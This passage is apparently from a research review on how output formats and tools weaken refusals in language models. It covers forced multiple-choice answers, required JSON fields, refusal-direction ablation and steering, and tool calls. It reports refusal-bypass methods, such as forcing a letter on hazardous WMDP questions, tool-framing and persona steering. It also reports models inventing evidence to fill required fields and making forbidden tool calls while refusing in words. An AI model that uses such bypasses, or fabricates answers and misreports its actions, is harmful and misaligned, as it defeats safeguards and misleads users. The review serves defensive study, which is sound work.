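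In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to reply with a letter. GPT-4o almost never objected, even when the prompt warned that the correct answer might be missing, yet it scored 100% when one of the answers was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 99% of the time with the warning and 0.1% without it. Both models could do the sums, so their failure to object is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the problems.

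### The options and the instruction to choose

Chen and colleagues' seven formats differ in how strongly they instruct the model as well as in layout. The comparison between an open question and a forced choice therefore combines at least two changes. Their figures for GPT-4o on the Chinese questions allow a rough separation:

| | No added instruction | Instruction to answer and give reasons |
|---|---|---|
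| No options | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Four harmful options | 1.3% | 31.0% |

Listing the options had almost no effect alone, and the instruction alone had a modest one. Together they raised the attack success rate by 30 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. The broader definition of success inflates this increase somewhat, because it counts preferring an option as a success, which a model can't do when no options are listed.

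Góral and colleagues varied the strength of the instruction more directly, using 50 questions whose options were all plainly wrong or unsafe, such as bad advice about household bleach. GPT-4o declined to choose 98% of the time when the prompt warned that there might be no correct answer, 88% with no warning, and 68% when the prompt told it to choose anyway. The rates for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B were 100%, 96% and 82%. The options stayed the same, so the instruction must have caused the drop in refusals. These refusal rates are higher than in most of Chen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because a bad answer is easier to reject than one that would serve the user's harmful purpose.

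*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on WMDP, a standard set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on open-ended versions made by removing the options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open-ended form. In multiple-choice form, they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest. A high score on such a test is evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge, but it is little evidence of whether the model would share that knowledge in conversation.

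The researchers then took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and added the parts of the multiple-choice prompt separately. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the word that opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. With the question and options alone, the probability was about 0.5. Adding a sentence that announced a multiple-choice question put it between 0.34 and 0.52, but adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05. Any model that obeys such an instruction will not begin its reply with "I", so the last figure partly measures obedience. Llama's continued tendency to refuse when given the options without the instruction is more informative.

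Epifantsev and colleagues also tested whether choosing an answer letter competes with refusing inside the model. They switched off the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that most promoted the answer letters in Llama. The probability of a refusal opening rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter and refusing therefore seem to compete, although the change was small and didn't appear in Qwen.

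The refusal signal in Llama was also about a third as strong for multiple-choice questions as for the same questions in open form. This could be because the model missed the harm, or because it recognised the harm and then followed the instruction to choose. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the harm signal by itself.

### Teaching a model to refuse a choice

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the failure by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained it only on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals, and the model began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too because it had learned to associate the layout with refusal.

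They then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless ones with answers, all in the same format. The ASR on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. As with SafeStyle, the form alone no longer predicted a refusal. The test used the same layout as the training, so it can't show whether the improvement carries over to other forms.

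### Required fields and invented evidence

Multiple-choice questions appear mostly in tests, but businesses routinely have models fill in forms. These forms are usually in JSON, a format for writing named fields and values so that another program can read them. A developer can make a field required and restrict its values to a fixed list. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) studied what models do when the honest value is missing from the list. The task tests honesty and contains no harmful request, but the model faces the same choice between following the format and declining to answer.

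Usman gave 13 models information that could not support an answer. One set of inputs described social media posts with a count of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked what people thought. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, or in a form with required fields and neither option. Any specific description of public opinion counted as an invention. The table shows how often the models invented one, with at least 40 trials per cell.

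| Model | Prose | Form with an escape | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. In prose, it wrote that it had no replies to go on. In forms, it used the escape option whenever there was one and invented public opinion every time there wasn't. When the fields were required, it did this even if instructed not to infer sentiment. Opus and Haiku mostly broke the format and explained the problem in prose. Their answers were honest, but a program that expects JSON would treat them as failures.

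Usman stresses that ten of the 13 models reached 100%, but nine of those ten already invented opinions most of the time in prose, so the form explains only a small part of their problem. They may also have ignored the escape for a different reason than GPT-5.5 did, because a model that hasn't detected the missing evidence wouldn't be expected to report it. Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored Chen and colleagues' refusal option, ignored the escape in every trial here.

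A second set of inputs was customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented details in every form with required fields but none in prose. It chose a customer mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but in the free-text field for a customer quotation it wrote that no quotation was available. The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets. Opus returned valid JSON in a structure of its own that reported insufficient data. When the ticket included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply avoiding the task.

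Software can also enforce a form by blocking any token that would break its format. This makes it impossible for a model to refuse in prose, whereas Chen and colleagues' models could always have ignored the instruction to choose. Usman tested five open models this way and included "insufficient evidence" among the allowed values. The models still invented an answer in every trial. Two of them chose "insufficient evidence" a total of 12 times, but only when rating how controversial the post was, after describing the public's mood.

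Commercial services provide a way to refuse outside the form. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value, which a developer's program receives in place of the completed form when the model declines an unsafe request. Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response with a label giving the reason the model stopped, and warns developers that monitoring only for errors will miss it. Such a channel should help with harmful requests if the model recognises them. It is less suited to a support ticket with no transcript, where the request is safe and only some of the fields lack an honest answer. Those fields still need a value for "unknown", as well as a model that will use it. (Tool calls have required fields too, and *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found a weaker refusal signal when the tool descriptions were in a structured format than when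 they were in plain text.)

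## Harm and refusal as separate signals inside the model

The multiple-choice results don't fully show whether a model missed the harm or detected it and complied anyway, because the reply looks the same in both cases. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine internal activity, meaning the numbers the model computes as it produces a reply. They try to separately measure a harm signal, which is activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a refusal signal, which is activity that predicts or produces a refusal.

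### Activations and directions

A transformer converts each token of its input into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. The numbers at a particular layer and token are the model's activations there. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a second component processes each token's list separately, and both add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate the probability of every possible next token, so anything in the request that affects the first word of the reply must have reached that list by then.

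A concept such as harm rarely corresponds to one number in the list. Researchers look instead for a direction, a pattern across the whole list whose strength they can measure and alter. The simplest way to find one is to take the difference in means. They run the model on a set A of harmful prompts and a set B of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and compute

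r = (mean of A − mean of B) / ‖mean of A − mean of B‖

The vertical bars stand for length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Dividing by this length gives r a length of one.

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers. Two harmful prompts produce (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing the difference by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

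We can measure how strongly the direction is present in some activations by multiplying each number by the matching number in r and adding the results. This sum, or reading, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 for the harmful average and 1.2 for the harmless average. A new prompt at (4, 1) has a reading of 3.2, which is below the midpoint of 3.7 between the two averages, so the prompt is closer to the harmless average.

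A reading only measures the direction, so researchers test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour by changing it while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of r to the activations. Adding 5r to (2, 0) gives (5, 4), which gives a typical harmless prompt the activations of a typical harmful one. If the model then refuses the harmless prompt, strengthening the direction is enough to cause a refusal. Ablation removes the direction's contribution, so the reading becomes zero and (5, 4) becomes (1.28, −0.96). If the model stops refusing a prompt after ablation, the refusal depended on that direction.

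Both tests need a control, because a large change in almost any direction can disrupt a model. The usual control repeats the test with a random direction. Zhong and Li (2026) used this control in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. When they strengthened a direction associated with a compliant persona, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing that direction a little later in the network brought refusals back to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at the same layer left them at 1.6%, so the recovery was specific to the persona direction.

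### The refusal direction

Much of the research on refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. In every model they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

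The yoga reply shows why the direction is hard to interpret. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and used the name "refusal direction" to describe what it does.

Later studies, which Zhong and Li summarise, found that refusal involves several directions and develops gradually across the late layers. One direction can be enough to switch refusals on or off even if others also contribute.

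### Where each signal appears in the prompt

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need cases where one occurs without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful instructions that a model mistakenly answered and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. They studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at two places in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The second belongs to the chat template, a fixed set of markers that software adds to every user message to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model has processed the complete instruction by the time it reaches either token, so both can carry information about all of it. They chose these places after noticing that models refused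 significantly fewer harmful instructions when the closing markers were missing.

At each place, they computed the average activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless instructions that it answered. Then they checked which average the mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful instructions | Closer to answered harmless instructions |
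| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless instructions | Closer to refused harmful instructions |

Activity at the end of the instruction matched the kind of request, and activity at the end of the prompt matched the model's response. The study also checked neighbouring tokens, but none of them sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in all the models.

Zhao and colleagues note that this pattern could also have another explanation. Activity at the end of the prompt might represent harm too, and the model might have misjudged the requests it got wrong. To test this with steering, they took a harm direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not show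 that the directions had different roles.

Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which the two directions should lead to different answers. They described what a user wanted, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The slides that accompany the paper give these examples:

| Request described | Normal answer | With a changed harm direction | With the refusal direction added |
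|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a weapon | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The weapon example is more informative than the cake example. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, but the answer changed to "No". In the cake example, the model could have answered "No" because it is correct or because the refusal direction may promote words like "No".

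Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal, while the harm direction changes how the model assesses the request. Their test doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline, because a model that replies "No" has answered the question.

### How a model can detect harm and still comply

If harm and refusal are separate signals, one can change without the other. Zhao and colleagues measured both signals on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The refusal signal was low overall, but for some types of jailbreak the harm signal stayed high. The harm signal also barely changed after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions.

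The harm signal could serve as a filter. Zhao and colleagues classified each request by whether its activations at the end of the instruction were closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, this method was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Qwen2 answered many of these requests even though its activations contained the information needed to refuse them.

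After a model detects harm, that information still has to reach the end of the prompt, strengthen the refusal signal there and affect the choice of words before the model refuses. *How Alignment Routes* traces part of this path in twelve models from six labs, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the middle layers, an attention head responds to the detected content and activates later heads that push the model towards refusal. In larger models, groups of heads do this. The first head contributes less than 1% of the direct effect on the output, but causal tests showed that the refusal depends on it. A small disturbance at that point could therefore prevent a refusal without removing the harm signal.

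A refusal can also fail late in the model's processing. In Zhong and Li's experiment with the compliant persona, adding the refusal direction at late layers partly restored Llama's refusals, but adding it at an early layer did not. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computed the refusal signal but failed to express it. With the persona, 56% of Llama's replies were incoherent or otherwise degraded, so the persona did not simply turn refusals into useful harmful answers.

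These results make it plausible that a missing refusal signal explains the multiple-choice failures, but they don't establish it. Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks rather than matched pairs, and the harm signal stayed high for only some of the jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026), which also found separate harm and refusal directions, reports that attacks suppress both before the model begins its reply. The harm signal may also be harder to measure than the refusal signal, because Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk. A harm direction built from requests about violence could give a low reading for fraud even if the model has detected it.

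### Reliance on the chat template

Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal signal in the chat template, which is the same for every request. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety decisions depend on that part of the prompt. They studied six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and matched each harmful instruction with a harmless one with the same number of tokens.

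They first measured how much the final token attended to the instruction and to the closing template markers in each attention head. When the instruction was harmful, some heads shifted attention strongly from the instruction to the template markers.

To find out whether this mattered, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took activations from a harmless instruction, put them into the run for a harmful one, and measured

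effect = P(model complies after patching) − P(model complies without patching)

Patching the template region increased compliance more than patching the instruction region did. Leong and colleagues call this template-anchored safety. The template markers have no harmful content of their own, so the decision must depend on information that reaches them from the instruction.

Some of this difference is probably not specific to safety. The template includes the last token before the reply, and the model computes its first word from that token's activations, so patching near that point might strongly affect many kinds of decision. Comparing refusal with a decision unrelated to safety, such as which language to reply in, would show how much of the reliance on the template is specific to refusal.

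The same study also found that common attacks disturbed the information about harm at the template positions, which links the template more closely to safety failures. Leong and colleagues then used what they had learned at those positions to detect harmful content while the model was writing its reply and steer it back towards safety, which significantly reduced attack success rates. Checking again during the reply could help with harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, because the model would no longer depend on a single decision made before the first word.

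### Which information refusal depends on

A model may represent much more about a request than whether it is harmful, including whether the action is dishonest, cruel or unfair. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) investigated how much of this information affects refusals in four open-weight models. The study measured the refusal decision at the template tokens just before the reply, where activations vary in only about 8 to 15 independent ways, far fewer than at the tokens of the request.

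The most detailed experiment used OLMo-3-7B. Reblitz-Richardson derived a set of moral directions from stories, fables and everyday ethical statements, then took 42 pairs of closely worded requests on which the model's moral judgment should differ. One illustrative pair asks for help embezzling an employer's funds or for help managing them honestly. The experiment copied activity from one request into the run for the other and measured how far the refusal signal moved. It also measured the signal for moral judgment, which separates approval from disapproval. For each signal,

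R(k) = change from copying k moral directions / change from copying all the activity

| Moral directions copied (k) | R for moral judgment | R for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying only a harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about the same as copying any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and only slightly on the wider moral information. The paper calls this harm-keyed routing.

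The evidence for the limit on refusal is stronger than the evidence for the gap between refusal and judgment. On one measure the gap was 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.39), so it could be zero. The harm direction also accounts for only a third of the change in OLMo's refusal signal. The other causes remain unidentified and could include spurious cues in the wording.

The other three models gave different results:

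| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Mainly harm | Copying 16 moral directions gives 0.24, and harm alone gives 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral information | Copying moral directions gives 0.85, and harm alone gives 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than harm alone, but how much is unclear | Copying 16 moral directions gives 0.54, and harm alone gives 0.38, on only 19 pairs |
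| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm | The refusal direction resembles the harm direction, but there was no copying experiment |

The same measurement can mean different things in different models. Llama forms its refusal at an earlier layer than OLMo does, so a test at the same late layer might measure OLMo while the refusal is still forming and Llama after it has formed. Such differences matter for research on form because a layout that weakens one model's refusals by disturbing a narrow harm signal might have little effect on a model whose refusals depend on more information.

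Models trained on the same data can differ too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 small models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset that differed only in their random seed. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The results had a correlation of 0.984 when only the later training was repeated with the examples in a different order, compared with 0.811 between separate pretraining runs on the same data. They compared the models' behaviour, not their internal directions, but the result is a reason not to treat one copy of a model as typical of its training.

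### A causal result that failed its control

Reblitz-Richardson also ran Zhao and colleagues' "Certainly" and "No" test on newer models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, which seemed to confirm that the direction affects how a model assesses harm.

The Llama result did not hold up when Reblitz-Richardson used additions of matched size and compared the harm direction with a random one. The harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The paper therefore bases its causal claim on Qwen. Zhao and colleagues tested earlier Llama models, so this doesn't refute their result, but it shows that the result may not extend to every model.

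### What a probe can and cannot show

Many of these studies use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a prompt from a model's activations. The reading along r with a cutoff at the midpoint is one example. If a probe works on new prompts, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe detected moral content in OLMo's activations with 100% accuracy at every stage of training examined, yet copying moral directions had only a limited effect on the model's refusals.

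A probe may succeed without detecting the intended property. If the harmful prompts in a test mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, a probe can separate them by vocabulary, even in an untrained network. Probes that read the last token of an instruction are especially prone to this problem, because the two groups may tend to end in different words. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts reduce the risk, as do test prompts that share little vocabulary with those used to build the probe.

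Steering, ablation and patching provide better evidence that the model uses a signal, because they change the activations and measure what happens. However, an artificial change can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Copying activations between two real requests reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since the resulting mixture may still be unnatural.

In experiments on form, a change of form can also raise a probe's readings without widening the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose that, in the two-number model, putting any request into a form with required fields adds (3, 1) to its activations. This raises every reading by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The average harmless request rises from 1.2 to 3.8 and crosses the old cutoff of 3.7, so the probe now labels it harmful. The average harmful request rises from 6.2 to 8.8. These higher readings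 don't show that the harm signal has grown stronger, because the gap between the two averages is still 5.

The harm signal for harmful requests in a new form means little without the signal for harmless requests in the same form for comparison. If the gap between the two shrinks, the form has made the harm harder to detect. If the gap stays the same and the model still answers the harmful requests, the failure probably lies in a later step or in a higher refusal threshold, meaning that the model needs a stronger harm signal before it refuses.

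## Tool calls: the same request as an action

When a user asks an assistant to enter the bakery's secret recipe into a shopping program, the assistant has to refuse to make a tool call rather than to give an explanation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo et al., 2026) found that open models refuse far fewer harmful requests when they have tools. The paper concludes from measurements inside the models that they still detect the harm but apply a higher threshold for refusing.

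Other studies found a similar drop. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared 1,040 pairs of harmful requests. In each pair, one request stated the goal directly and the other expressed it through tool operations.

| Model | Refusal rate, stated directly | Refusal rate, as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

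A model judge rated the two versions in nearly every pair as having the same meaning. But the tool versions broke the goal into a series of ordinary-looking calls, so they changed more than the layout. Rodríguez and colleagues instead kept the wording of each task fixed and changed what surrounded it.

### Adding the tools in steps

The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public test set of harmful jobs for agents (models that act through tools). Each task comes with the software functions that would carry it out. Rodríguez and colleagues gave the tasks to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, under five conditions:

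- Plain chat: the model has no tools and must answer in prose.
- Agent prompt: the standing instructions describe an autonomous assistant that should act through its tools, but the model receives no tools.
- Tools present: the model sees descriptions of the functions for the task and of seven general tools, such as one for sending email. It must still answer in prose, and its standing instructions don't tell it to make calls.
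- Tools present with agent prompt: the model sees the same tools and must answer in prose, but the standing instructions again tell it to act through them.
- Told to call: the request itself also tells the model to carry out the task with its tools.

They wrote three versions of each closing instruction and sampled eight replies to each. The table shows how often the models refused, in percent.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt | Tools present | Tools present with agent prompt | Told to call |
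|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

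Describing the model as an agent had little effect by itself. Refusals began to fall when tools were added, even though the request still asked for prose. With the agent prompt, the presence of tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusals, depending on the model. Without the instruction to make calls, it accounted for 23% to 62%.

An instruction to call a tool lowered refusal rates further in every model, much as an instruction to choose did with multiple-choice questions. Refusal rates in chat did little to predict how far each model's rate would drop. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both refused at least 96% of the tasks in chat, but their refusal rates were 29.5% and 79.4% when the request included an instruction to call a tool.

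### How a higher threshold lets requests through

The refusal rate alone can't distinguish a weaker harm signal from a higher refusal threshold. Suppose five harmful requests have harm readings of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and two harmless ones have readings of 0 and 1. A model with a threshold of 2 refuses all five harmful requests and answers both harmless ones. If tools raise the threshold to 6, the model refuses only the requests at 7 and 9, and its refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 100% to 40%. If tools instead lower every harmful reading by 4 and leave the threshold at 2, the harmful readings become −1, 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the model again refuses two of the five.

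AUROC, a common measure, can tell the two cases apart. It is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful request has the higher reading, counting ties as half. It is 1 for the original readings, and raising the threshold doesn't change it. It drops to 0.6 when the harmful readings fall by 4, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

Rodríguez and colleagues found separate harm directions for chat prompts and for prompts with tools. The chat direction had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 on chat prompts, depending on the model, and 0.76 to 0.91 on tool prompts, so the harm signal was somewhat weaker with tools but still clearly present. Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer than one in ten harmful tasks when told to call a tool, yet the direction found from its tool prompts still had an AUROC of 0.89.

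The two directions were not the same, however. Their cosine similarity was between 0.22 and 0.71, while two estimates from the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94. To see whether different parts of the network were responsible, the researchers looked at individual neurons in four late layers. A neuron here is one unit in the component that processes each token separately. For neuron j, they computed

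Δs_j = mean of a_j(o_j · r) on harmful requests − mean of a_j(o_j · r) on harmless requests

where a_j is how active the neuron is, o_j is what it adds to the token's list of numbers when active, and r is a harm direction estimated from both settings together. A neuron with a large Δs_j does much to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers picked the neurons whose contribution was larger with tools than in chat, and those for which the reverse was true.

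The researchers then replaced the chosen neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests. In seven of the eight models, with at least 800 neurons selected, disabling the tool neurons lowered the harm reading on tool prompts more than disabling the chat neurons did, while disabling the chat neurons had the larger effect on chat prompts. Disabling randomly chosen but similar neurons also had a smaller effect. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its components. The experiment measured harm readings, not refusals, so it shows that partly different neurons carry the signal in tool and chat prompts, but not that this difference makes the models refuse less.

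Refusal rates at equal harm readings suggest that the models have a higher threshold for refusing with tools than in chat. With tools, they answered most requests below a certain reading and refused most of those above it. In chat, they refused at a high rate across nearly the whole range. The threshold here is the reading at which a model refuses half the time. With tools, it fell within the range of the harmful requests in all eight models. In five of them, the chat threshold was below the reading of every harmful request tested, so its exact position is unknown.

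The refusal rate differed most between tools and chat for the milder requests. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, it was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller among those with the highest readings.

Tools also lowered most of the harm readings, by about as much as they shifted readings along random directions. This general shift doesn't explain the higher threshold. If tools lower every reading by a similar amount, a tool prompt with a reading of 5 contains a more harmful request than a chat prompt with the same reading, so the model should be more likely to refuse it.

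The readings may reflect refusal as well as harm. Rodríguez and colleagues took them just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activity corresponded more closely to the model's response than to the kind of request. The harm and refusal directions were also closely aligned there. But Llama-3.1-8B rarely refused, so a pure refusal signal would hardly separate harmful tasks from harmless ones. The readings must therefore contain some information about harm.

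Another study tested the refusal signal more directly. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law for five open models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, and only a minority in most models. It mostly worked by stopping the model from making any call, and seldom by producing a safer one. A weak refusal signal therefore seems to be one cause of the unsafe calls but not the only one. (Rodríguez and colleagues also found that refusals with tools gave way more easily to an automated attack.)

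### The format of the tool descriptions

A model learns which tools it has from descriptions in its prompt, usually in JSON. *Tool Specifications Matter* separates the format of these descriptions from what they mean. It takes a refusal direction from chat prompts and measures how well it separates harmful from harmless requests in other prompts:

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
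|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Longer chat prompt, no tools | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Tools described in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

(All figures are AUROC.)

Rewriting the JSON descriptions as plain text recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost separation, although the tools were the same. The two versions are close to a matched pair, since the plain text left out only minor details, such as which fields were required. Keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones recovered little. Prompt length also mattered much less than the tools. The paper suggests that training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action, which would make the format a spurious cue.

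*Tool Specifications Matter* describes the result as a weakened refusal signal, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise that the harm signal survives, but their measurements differ less than these descriptions suggest. On Llama-3.1-8B's tool prompts, a direction found from chat prompts had an AUROC of 0.74 in one study and 0.81 in the other. A direction found from tool prompts did better in both, at 0.83 and 0.89. Tools seem to move some of the information to a different direction, so a probe built from chat prompts overstates the loss.

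The paper also proposes a safeguard, SafeKeep, in which the model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text. If it considers the request safe, the agent proceeds with the original JSON. Across four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with JSON descriptions reached only 45.0%, so much of the benefit came from the plain text. Judging by the paper's accuracy figures, SafeKeep also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agents handled correctly from about 98% to about 89%.

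### Refusing in words while making the call

An agent can refuse a request in text and carry it out with a tool call in the same exchange. The bakery's assistant might tell the customer that the recipe is secret but still enter it into the shopping program. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, for this contradiction. The models had simulated tools in fields such as finance and law, and a program checked for forbidden calls, such as opening confidential records.

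The standing instructions had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of tests with neutral instructions, 73% with a safety reminder, and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Claude's figures were 80%, 95% and 74%. But with neutral instructions, Claude made no calls in 74% of tests. In tests with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Much of Claude's advantage therefore came from using tools less often.

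Even with the safety reminder, the models refused in writing but still made a forbidden call in 219 tests, or about 5%. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call alongside 79.3% of its written refusals, compared with 7.2% for Claude.

These figures don't always mean that a model contradicted itself. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which comes after all the calls. A model might have opened a file, seen that it was confidential and then declined to share it. The call could still do harm, but the model would have refused because of something it learned after making the call.

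*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) avoids this problem by looking only at the message that contains the call, which the model writes before it sees any result. The study tested seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) with a tool that fetches web pages. In 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same message.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that written replies and tool calls come from partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the written replies. Nawal and colleagues found two reasons to think that the separation is incomplete. First, the decision to call a tool depends on the request's content. The models called the tool at least 95% of the time when asked only for a harmless summary of the same page, but between 8% and 90% of the time when the request was harmful. Second, the decision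 depended more on what the user wanted to do than on the subject. Replacing the harmful operation with a neutral phrase raised the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8.

They also fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers, none of which involved tools. In three models, calls for harmful requests then fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. The other four called the tool less often for harmless requests or stopped using it properly, so their results are weak evidence about safety. With one training run per model, this is only preliminary evidence that training on text can carry over to actions.

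### Different scoring for words and actions

Rodríguez and colleagues used a model judge to score the two conditions without tools. In the three conditions with tools, a program checked whether the tested model had called one of the functions for the task. Refusals start to drop where the scoring method changes, so the change in scoring could account for some of the drop.

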